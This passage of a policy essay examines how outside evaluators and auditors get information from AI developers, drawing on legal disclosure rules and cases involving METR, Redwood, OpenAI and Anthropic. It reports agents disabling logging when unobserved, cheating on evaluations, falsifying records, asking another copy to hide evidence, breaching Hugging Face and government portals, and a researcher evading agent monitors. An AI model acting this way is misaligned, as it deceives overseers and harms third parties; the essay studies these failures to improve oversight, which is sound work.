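Confidentiality agreements and controlled devices reduce the risk of leaks, but they don't help when an evaluator needs to publish the secret as evidence. In the invented case, the scoring rule explains why the model switched off the logging tool, but OpenAI or Anthropic might well regard it as valuable intellectual property. Without publishing the rule, the evaluator could report that training had rewarded a bad habit but couldn't show how, so readers would have to trust the evaluator.

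This is why the negotiations over publication matter. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after their leaders had endorsed evaluators' independence. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic then said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Even a temporary right of approval is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". It is unclear whether Anthropic would treat Faculty as a new firm.

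OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The summer pilot was stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expected more transparency in future. Apollo's terms are better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

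Besides the problem of control over the text, evaluators need the company to invite them back. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents influenced what they drafted, edited and redacted in the report on their August investigation. That concern may have been justified, but it gives evaluators a reason to soften a report, and that reason wouldn't appear in any contract. Resident inspectors don't depend on the plant's goodwill for their next visit, and embedded evaluators would need a similar legal right of access to be equally free.

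### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection that would remain even if a developer opened every file. Seeing a company's records doesn't by itself show whether its models are safe. Someone has to judge that from the records, and the methods for doing so are weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure test results mean much outside the test's particular settings.

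Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes reading safety evaluations the way scientists read experiments, by asking what the evaluators measured and which claims the result supports. Apollo's third claim, for example, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo searches the logs and finds nothing, it has measured how often its search flagged something. Whether that supports the claim depends on how much of the logs Apollo searched and how well the search recognises subversion.

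If an evaluator picks 3,000 records at random from a million, reads them all and finds no misbehaviour, a standard rule of thumb gives about 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3 divided by 3,000, or one in a thousand. Up to about 1,000 bad records could therefore remain among the million, even if the evaluator recognises every bad record they read. An evaluator who searches where an engineer advises is much more likely to find a rare problem, but if they find nothing, this calculation doesn't apply because the records weren't picked at random.

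There are too many records to realistically read them all, and evaluators are struggling to inspect them. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues explain in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators have to examine each step an agent took, not only the outcome, because agents may take shortcuts. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach used other AI agents to look for harmful actions and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

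Focus is a better argument for OpenAI's narrow scopes than secrecy is. A team with four months to examine a defined claim can design a search and report how thorough it was, while a team with access to the whole company might read widely and produce only a list of impressions. But a scope that both sides agree on beforehand covers what they already suspect. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) listed protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment, and those blind spots may well lie outside the agreed claims.

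METR's agreement suggests a way to combine checking defined claims with open searching, since METR can follow whatever looks odd within its chosen training run. An evaluator with broader access could divide its time between the two and report the results separately. It would also need to say what it could not examine. Under Apollo's agreement, each of its two reports must list the questions that Apollo could not assess.

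## Can an overseer know what to ask? Evidence from courts and insurance

An evaluator who can search a developer's files has to decide where to look, and an auditor who works by request has to decide what to ask for. Supporters of access on request are more confident than supporters of a duty to disclose that an outsider can make these choices well. Lawmakers and judges have faced the same disagreement over civil lawsuits, criminal trials and insurance. In each field they have at some point changed the rules, sometimes towards a duty to disclose and sometimes towards access on request.

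### Civil lawsuits

The two sides in an American federal lawsuit get information from each other through *discovery*. Since 1938 the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure have let each side demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath before trial. McKenna and Wiggins (1998) write in *Empirical Research on Civil Discovery* that the rules were meant to end "trial by ambush and surprise", and that lawyers ran the process with little involvement from judges.

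For decades discovery was mostly access on request, and it seems to have worked fairly well. A survey by Columbia University researchers in the 1960s found that discovery often produced evidence the parties would not otherwise have had, according to the rulemakers' notes in Justia's *Rule 26*. Lawyers usually needed few requests. McKenna and Wiggins describe a 1978 study of more than 3,000 cases in which 52 percent had no formal discovery and fewer than 5 percent had more than ten requests. Many lawsuits are about familiar things, such as a car crash or an unpaid bill, and an experienced lawyer knows which documents those things produce.

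In 1993 the rulemakers added a duty to disclose information without waiting for a request. Under Rule 26(a)(1), each side had to name everyone likely to have information relevant to "disputed facts alleged with particularity in the pleadings" (the filings in which the parties set out their claims and defences), and hand over or describe the relevant documents. The duty covered unfavourable information, so a manufacturer had to name even an engineer whose testimony would ruin its defence.

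The words "with particularity" meant that a party still had to know something before it could benefit from disclosure. A party that alleged only that a product was dangerous was entitled to less than one that named the faulty valve. The Federal Judicial Center's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (1991) shows that the rulemakers first considered a broader duty to disclose information that "bears significantly on any claim or defense".

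Justice Antonin Scalia objected to the 1993 rule when the Supreme Court approved it. He thought it would make lawyers use their professional skills to help their clients' opponents, since they would have to work out what the other side would find relevant. This objection is weaker for AI audits because the auditor isn't suing the developer. But a developer's lawyers may not see much difference if the auditor's report could lead to a fine.

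The rule also let each federal district opt out, and many did. In 2000 the rulemakers ended the local opt-outs but narrowed the duty. A party now has to volunteer only the witnesses and documents that it "may use to support its claims or defenses". The opponent has to ask for anything else, including the unfavourable information it would most want. According to a committee report published by U.S. Courts, the rulemakers had never intended the 1993 changes to stay in exactly that form.

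### What researchers found

Two large studies looked at mandatory disclosure in the 1990s. *Discovery Management* (Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues, 1998) used data from 20 federal districts that adopted different policies after a 1990 law required courts to reduce cost and delay. It covered 5,222 cases filed in 1992 and 1993, and 4,061 lawyers answered its survey. Three of the districts made lawyers disclose important information about their own side's claims or defences. Three others extended this to both sides' claims, which is closer to the duty proposed for AI developers.

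Mandatory disclosure made no statistically significant difference to how long cases lasted or how many hours lawyers spent on them. In cases that lasted more than nine months, lawyers worked an estimated eight hours more if disclosure took place, but the estimate was so uncertain that disclosure might have saved time. In an earlier analysis, lawyers worked significantly fewer hours in the three districts where the duty to disclose covered both sides' claims, but Kakalik and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from so few districts.

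Lawyers who disclosed voluntarily spent an estimated 14 fewer hours on their cases, but this may only be because less quarrelsome lawyers were more willing to disclose. Similarly, the AI companies that volunteer information now could be the ones with the least to hide, so their experience may not help much in predicting what would happen if the law required every company to disclose.

Compliance was poor in the mandatory districts, where lawyers reported early disclosure in only 60 percent of cases and described half of mandatory disclosures as "pro forma", or made only to satisfy the rule. Together, these figures suggest that only about three in ten cases had full disclosure. Yet lawyers hardly ever asked a judge to enforce the duty. As Kakalik and colleagues point out, a lawyer who received too little could instead ignore the problem or make an ordinary discovery request. If AI developers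 had a duty to disclose but overseers had no right to ask for information, overseers would lack the second option.

These cases were too early to test the 1993 rule. *Discovery and Disclosure Practice, Problems, and Proposals for Change* (Willging, Shapard and colleagues, 1997) reports a survey of lawyers done for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, after the rule took effect. Questionnaires went to 2,000 lawyers in 1,000 closed cases, and 1,178 replied. About 500 of those who replied had taken part in initial disclosure and described its effects in their own case.

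| Effect of initial disclosure on | Increased | No effect | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's litigation expenses | 16% | 45% | 39% |
| Time from filing to the end of the case | 7% | 62% | 32% |
| Amount of discovery | 10% | 47% | 43% |
| Number of disputes about discovery | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| Prospects of settlement | 36% | 59% | 6% |

Most lawyers who noticed an effect thought it was a good one. A statistical analysis linked disclosure to shorter cases but not to lower costs. Disclosure didn't replace requests, since 89 percent of the lawyers who reported disclosure also reported other discovery.

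The survey gives little support to the fear that a duty to disclose will overwhelm the recipient with information. Only 2 percent of the lawyers complained of excessive disclosure, while 19 percent said disclosure was too brief or incomplete. However, only 1 percent reported that a court had punished someone for failing to disclose, so the result may not hold for a duty with heavy penalties.

Disclosure worked less well in the cases that most resemble an AI audit. Among lawyers in cases worth more than $500,000, 29 percent said it had made the procedure fairer, compared with 40 percent in smaller cases. When the parties were on bad terms, lawyers were more likely to say disclosure had increased discovery, perhaps because they didn't trust what they received.

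Lawyers may also have overstated their own compliance. Kakalik and colleagues cite a survey in eastern Pennsylvania in which more than 90 percent of lawyers said they had done more than the minimum to comply. The lawyers thought only a little over two-thirds of their opponents had done so.

Neither study measured whether the duty to disclose brought out damaging facts that requests would have missed. Willging and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of lawyers thought disclosure and discovery had produced too little information, but a lawyer who never received a document may not know it exists. The studies provide almost no evidence on whether outsiders know what to ask. They are better evidence that courts can impose a duty to disclose without much extra cost or many extra disputes.

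### Questions from the court

Federal courts tried a stronger duty in the Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot, which began in Arizona and northern Illinois in 2017 and ran for three years. Participating judges ordered both sides to answer a standard set of questions before they began other discovery. The answers had to include relevant facts, favourable or unfavourable, even if the party didn't plan to use them. The parties couldn't agree to skip this step.

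The pilot usefully combined the two rules. The court supplied the questions, so a party didn't have to understand its opponent's business to ask them. The questions were also broad enough to work much like a duty to disclose. An AI regulator could issue similar standard questions to every developer, which would stop a company from choosing an auditor who asked easier ones. Arizona was probably a favourable place for the pilot because its state courts had required broad disclosure since 1992, so many local lawyers were used to it.

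### Criminal trials

American criminal law first tied the prosecution's duty to disclose evidence to a request from the defense, then made the request less important. In the late 1950s John Brady admitted taking part in a Maryland robbery in which a man died, but said his companion, Charles Boblit, had done the killing. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements to the police. The prosecution showed him several but held back one in which Boblit admitted the killing.

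In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's right to due process, even if they act in good faith, when they withhold favourable evidence that he has requested and that is material to his guilt or punishment. Brady's lawyer had asked for the right documents and still hadn't received the one that mattered, so the case shows that even a well-chosen request can fail. The Court didn't decide what prosecutors must disclose to a defendant who never asks.

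The Court answered that question in *United States v. Agurs* (1976). Linda Agurs had stabbed James Sewell in a motel room and claimed self-defence. Sewell had earlier convictions for assault and carrying a deadly weapon, which might have supported her account. Her lawyer hadn't asked for Sewell's criminal record, and the prosecution hadn't volunteered it.

The Court said that prosecutors must sometimes disclose evidence without a request, but it made the test harder for defendants who hadn't asked for anything specific. They could overturn a conviction only if the undisclosed evidence created a reasonable doubt that didn't otherwise exist, and Agurs lost under that test. The Court reasoned that a prosecutor can learn from a specific request what the defence considers important, but that a request for everything favourable gives him no better notice than no request at all.

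If a court took the same view of the open-ended question at the end of an AI auditor's request list, the question would add very little unless the law punished misleading answers, as the British Companies Act does.

*United States v. Bagley* (1985) largely removed the distinction. Hughes Bagley's lawyer had asked about any "deals, promises or inducements" offered to witnesses, and the government disclosed none. Bagley later used freedom of information requests to obtain contracts under which federal agents had agreed to pay the two main witnesses. The Court adopted a single test for cases with a specific request, a general request or no request. Under it, undisclosed evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

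Asking still mattered in one respect, because an incomplete answer to a specific request could, as Justice Harry Blackmun wrote, lead the defence to assume that the evidence didn't exist and abandon a line of investigation. An AI auditor could make the same mistake. If it asked for all tests of interference with monitoring and the developer sent twelve clean results but left out a thirteenth, the auditor might spend its remaining days on something else and never learn of the omission.

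Prosecutors also can't protect themselves by staying uninformed. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), Louisiana argued that it shouldn't be responsible for favourable evidence that the police had never passed to the prosecutor. The Court held that a prosecutor must find out what favourable evidence others working for the government on the case know about, including the police. Otherwise the police would in effect decide what the defence and the court could see.

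The courts had good reason to rely less on requests. A defendant may know that he is innocent but not that a witness described a different man or that a detective paid an informant. That evidence is in government files, held by people who are trying to convict him.

Even so, the current rule leaves the prosecution to judge its own evidence. Before the trial, a prosecutor has to guess whether a document would change the outcome. If the guess is wrong, the defence may find out years later or never.

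The National Registry of Exonerations, an American project that records cases in which convicted people were later cleared, studied 2,400 exonerations since 1989. It found that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44 percent of them (*Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, 2020).

The 44 percent figure describes exonerations and can't be applied to all prosecutions. Courts clear very few convicted people, and finding hidden evidence is one of the best ways to get a case reopened, so cases with hidden evidence are bound to be overrepresented. Exonerations are also concentrated in serious crimes such as murder, where lawyers and journalists are more willing to spend years investigating. On the other hand, the figure leaves out concealment that nobody has discovered. The Registry's work shows that even a constitutional duty to disclose can fail many times,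 but it can't show the rate of failure.

### Insurance

English insurance law moved in the opposite direction for ordinary customers, from a duty to disclose to a duty to answer questions. The original duty comes from *Carter v. Boehm* (1766). George Carter was the governor of Fort Marlborough, a British trading post on Sumatra. He insured himself for a year from October 1759 against a foreign enemy capturing the fort, and the French captured it in April 1760. The underwriter, Charles Boehm, refused to pay because Carter hadn't told him how weak the fort was or that the French might attack.

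Lord Mansfield, the judge, explained why someone buying insurance can't withhold such facts. The facts needed to judge a risk "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", and an insurer who doesn't have them will misjudge the chance of a loss. But Carter won. Mansfield thought an underwriter in London could assess the course of the war better than a governor in Sumatra. Boehm also knew that the governor must have had some reason to fear an attack, yet he "signed this policy, without asking a question".

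Lawmakers and later judges were much harder on customers. The Marine Insurance Act 1906, whose principles courts also applied to other insurance, required buyers to volunteer every material fact. If a buyer left one out, even innocently, the insurer could cancel the policy and refuse the whole claim. A householder who answered every question on the form honestly could still have a claim refused for not mentioning something the form didn't ask about. Most householders didn't know they had this duty.

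The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 abolished consumers' duty to volunteer information to insurers. Consumers now have to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything to the insurer, which in practice mostly means answering its questions carefully. Whether they took reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the questions were. If the insurer didn't ask about something, it normally can't refuse a claim because the consumer failed to mention it.

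Parliament kept a duty to disclose for businesses but rewrote it in the Insurance Act 2015. A business must make a "fair presentation of the risk". It has to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, including anything a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. The search may have to cover information held outside the company, for example by its insurance broker.

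The Act also requires the business to present the information in a way that would be "reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer". According to the official explanatory notes, this requirement is partly aimed at "data dumping", in which a business overwhelms the insurer with undigested material. A very short or cryptic presentation can also fail the test.

A business that doesn't disclose every material circumstance can still comply by giving enough information to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. For example, a factory owner might write that there had been two small fires in the solvent store and that an engineer's report was available. The insurer would then have to ask for the report if it wanted the details. This is a sensible way to share the work, because the insurer can decide how much it needs to know once the owner has pointed out the danger.

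Both Acts also made the consequences of honest mistakes less severe. Unless the customer acted deliberately or recklessly, the outcome depends on what the insurer would have done if it had known the truth. If it would have charged more, for instance, it can reduce the payment in proportion.

The insurance Acts are evidence of what lawmakers concluded after long consultation, not an experiment comparing the rules. The split lawmakers chose is still informative because insurers have plenty of experience with both kinds of customer.

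### When questions are enough

Questions work well for consumer insurance because the risks are standard and the insurer is the expert. A motor insurer has records of huge numbers of accidents and knows that a driver's age, address and previous claims matter. The driver doesn't know how much each of these matters, and might describe the car's colour but leave out an old speeding conviction. A well-designed form therefore works much better than asking the driver to guess what is relevant.

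Insurers' questions work less well when the danger is specific to one customer. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 lists "special or unusual facts relating to the risk" among its examples of what may be material. For example, a chemical company might store two substances together that would react violently in a flood. An insurer could ask about storage and about floods without asking about that combination, even though the company's own safety manager might already know about it.

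An audit of an AI developer has features of both. The auditor can ask every company some fairly standard questions, such as whether it followed its published safety framework, who approved a release and how many tests it ran. Relying on developers to work out that auditors want the records that answer them would be wasteful. A right to request those records should be enough, provided the developer has to answer.

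A new model's behavior is closer to the chemical company's problem, and here the auditor is in a weaker position than the insurer. Insurers can learn from decades of claims, while evaluators have only a few years of experience with models that keep changing, so a question that would have found last year's worst problem may miss this year's. The auditor can test the model itself, an advantage underwriters usually lack, but that helps only with the versions the auditor receives.

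Like the prosecution in a criminal trial, the developer also holds the evidence and wants a particular result. Most of its employees may be honest, but some prosecutors who didn't pass on evidence were honest too. They thought it was unimportant, or the police had never given it to them. A duty to disclose, with a right to ask for more, is therefore the better starting point for unusual findings about a model.

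The business insurance rule would suit the two-page note from the invented case well. The developer could write near the front of its submission: "An earlier checkpoint disabled a logging tool when it appeared to be unobserved. We changed the training and the final model passed the same test. The records are available." That would probably be enough to put a competent auditor on notice, and the developer wouldn't have to decide whether the fault was still dangerous.

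Putting the note on page 6,000 of an archive of test results would not be enough. If a reasonable search would have included asking the safety team, the manager who prepared the submission could not excuse leaving the note out by saying he had never heard of it. But if the developer included those three sentences and the auditor didn't follow them up, the auditor would be in much the same position as Boehm.

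## What AI developers have told outside investigators so far

Several AI developers have answered outsiders' questions, handed over unpublished documents and reported incidents. Most of the well-documented cases involve the nonprofit evaluator METR, which usually publishes the terms under which it worked. The developers agreed to take part, so these cases are less informative about reluctant companies.

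### The assurance checklist

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR could read the model's written-out reasoning in some of its tests. But test results alone weren't conclusive, because a capable enough model might do badly on purpose, or OpenAI might have trained it in a way that hid its reasoning. METR therefore listed the assumptions its conclusions depended on, in what it called an "assurance checklist", and asked OpenAI whether they were true.

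| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer, summarised |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
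| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

The last assumption is similar to the open question in the model request list. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

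A developer could still have left out the two-page note from the invented case and answered truthfully. METR's main results were about what GPT-5 was able to do, and a note about what an earlier checkpoint tended to do wouldn't directly contradict them.

Readers can't check how much the answers left open, because the public has only summaries. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the published report omitted details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. He may be right, but the meaning of such answers depends a lot on words such as "direct" and "known".

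METR used a longer checklist in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. METR said that it had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and assumed they were true. In August OpenAI had said that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve its model's performance. In November it said that it had shared any such technique with METR, which is more useful because an evaluator can test a technique it has received. METR did not assess the broader risk of a model sabotaging its developer, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with OpenAI.

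By June 2026 OpenAI was telling outside investigators about incidents as well as answering their questions. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

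METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. But it warned that later models might get better at evading the monitors, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise it. GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part in the breach, so METR wasn't necessarily wrong about that model. But a developer can share only the incidents it has noticed, and these are weak evidence about the ones it missed.

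OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidentiality, and METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible", and let METR review the report. According to METR's review (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, unredacted sample data from earlier tests, and a draft in which one of Anthropic's own teams criticised the report.

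Sharing the internal criticism was useful because staff who know the company well had already looked for weak points in the argument, and METR could read their findings instead of having to rediscover them. An outside overseer could ask any developer for documents of this kind.

In 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also assessed the redactions, considering their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text was material. Anthropic had said in the report that it removed text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit, and it asked reviewers to comment on its choices.

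Letting somebody outside the company read the passages withheld from the public, and say whether they matter, is a good way to handle secrets. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, drew on a version of another Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public version. However, comparing the two versions can't reveal a fact that Anthropic left out of both.

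*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* also disclosed unresolved disagreements with reviewers. Anthropic largely agreed with its internal and outside reviewers but did not endorse every concern. It thought more discussion might have settled some of the differences, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's case with METR's objections, which they couldn't do if a developer had the final say over both.

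### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published a *Frontier Risk Report* on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think agents could hide a large one from an active investigation.

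METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR drew these from public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in its own tests. The list would have been shorter if the companies had not disclosed incidents.

METR relied on the companies' word for some important facts. For example, the companies said they had not deliberately trained their models to make their reasoning look legible. Such training might make the reasoning look clear to a monitor even if it didn't reflect what the model was really doing.

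For one part of its work, METR relied on its own testing rather than on anyone's statement. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard, because they do their hardest thinking in writing, where monitors can read it. A questionnaire would probably not have produced this result, because Anthropic would have had to run the experiment before answering.

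METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR used in public. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of this process. Approving evidence is less intrusive than approving conclusions, but a company could still withhold the most persuasive example. METR's list of its work in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a second exercise for August to October 2026. METR prefers to repeat such exercises periodically rather than tie each one to a model release.

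### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed case so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI agents under test worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000.

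*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last one. The report also lists what the investigators could not examine: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs.

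OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and the investigators' own evidence supported this. They had no mandate to check its reason for the start date. OpenAI had publicly described related behaviour in training since May and further damage to its own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation's scope.

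METR had recently proposed what an independent investigation of such an incident should involve. The table compares The Decoder's account of that proposal with what Wijk and colleagues got.

| METR's proposal | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents involved; no use of the internal model behind the other 95% or so |
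| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data, for the most thorough investigations | None, for the same reason |

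OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant the investigators had to infer from old records how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances, which a supervised experiment might have shown them.

The most useful lesson for auditors is that even a cooperative developer can start with too narrow a selection of transcripts. OpenAI originally invited the team for two days and provided about 285, which it had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that took part in other ways. The investigators noted the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple rule meant to find every agent that had used the main channel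 for messages. Wijk and colleagues say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. They got the additional transcripts because they could examine the first batch and object.

To test whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit more than 90 percent of the activity. An auditor could use the same method elsewhere, for example to check a developer's list of safety tests against its computing records, although the method can't find anything missing from both.

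OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. However, some of the agents had falsified small parts of their own records.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Wijk and colleagues couldn't read everything, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages. Those agents missed a large amount of data in one case and reported differences between datasets that didn't exist in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the breach, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They found no specific case of this, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

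An OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had sometimes learned to collaborate in training, which might explain why so many of them joined in. The investigators couldn't follow this lead because their seven questions didn't cover training.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators made some changes in response but say they stand by their substantive conclusions.

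### The comparison with air-crash investigators

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period. Critics in online discussions thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and some objected to calling the work independent when OpenAI controlled the questions, the dates and the redactions. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused them records from before the attack. Another wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air crashes, and a law requiring AI companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

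The critics are right about legal powers. The NTSB decides what to investigate, can issue subpoenas and doesn't need an airline's permission to publish its findings. With similar powers, the team could have looked at training, gone back to May, followed the researcher's lead and asked to run the main model under supervision. But the transcripts would have been just as long, and a government agency would also have had to decide how far to trust AI agents to read them.

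Some of the criticism of the report seems too harsh. OpenAI supplied far more than the original agreement required, and the investigators disclosed the limits in unusual detail, including ones that embarrassed them. Their account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July deserves a fair amount of trust. But it gives almost no basis for judging whether OpenAI's training or safeguards were at fault, which is what a crash investigator would most want to know.

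Goyal and colleagues describe METR and Redwood's investigation as the only external investigation of the breach. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Those advisers were working for OpenAI on its own report, however, which is a different job from investigating and publishing separately. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm what it said.

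### When developers reported incidents

Outside investigators cannot examine an incident they don't know about. Developers have disclosed several incidents without a formal demand, though the circumstances varied widely.

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI about the breach when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then disclosed this publicly, which was better than waiting for the FBI to work it out, though it had little reason to expect the breach to stay secret. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described the related behaviour seen in training. METR and Redwood were already asking questions by then.

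Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came soon after OpenAI's admission, so public attention may have influenced its timing. Google confirmed an incident only after a press report.

In June, OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Goyal and colleagues cite breaches of Australian government websites among the events that led to calls for better independent oversight.

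| Incident | Delay | Had anyone asked? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | At least a week before OpenAI realised | The victim had already contacted the FBI |
| OpenAI: related behaviour in training | 66 to 96 days from its start in May to the talk on 5 August | Investigators were already asking about the breach |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 72 to 101 days from access; 10 to 40 days from when OpenAI knew | Unclear |
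| Anthropic: three organisations | 91 to 120 days from the earliest tests in April | Unclear, but OpenAI's case was already public |
| Google: confirmed incident | Unclear | The press had already reported it |
| Four developers: incidents in METR's risk report | Unclear | Yes, as part of METR's exercise |

The ranges reflect dates that give only the month. They also combine two delays, the time a company takes to find out about a problem and the time it then takes to tell someone. The Medicare case is the clearest example of both. The wait after August was at least ten days, longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois set for incidents covered by their laws, and a duty to disclose could have shortened it. Such a duty would not have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI didn't know, because that delay depends on monitoring or on somebody else noticing.

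These few cases show what developers can share with outsiders. For example, Anthropic has let outsiders read unredacted reports, and OpenAI has handed over more than a thousand transcripts. A single case is also enough to show that a developer may not know what its own agents have done. But the cases can't show how often developers stay silent, because nobody knows the total number of incidents. The table also probably understates delays, since it leaves out incidents that companies still haven't disclosed.

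Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would be a mistake for a similar reason. A developer may report many incidents because its models are worse, its monitoring is better or its managers are more candid, and it may report none because it hasn't looked for them.

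## Does a duty to disclose discourage developers from testing?

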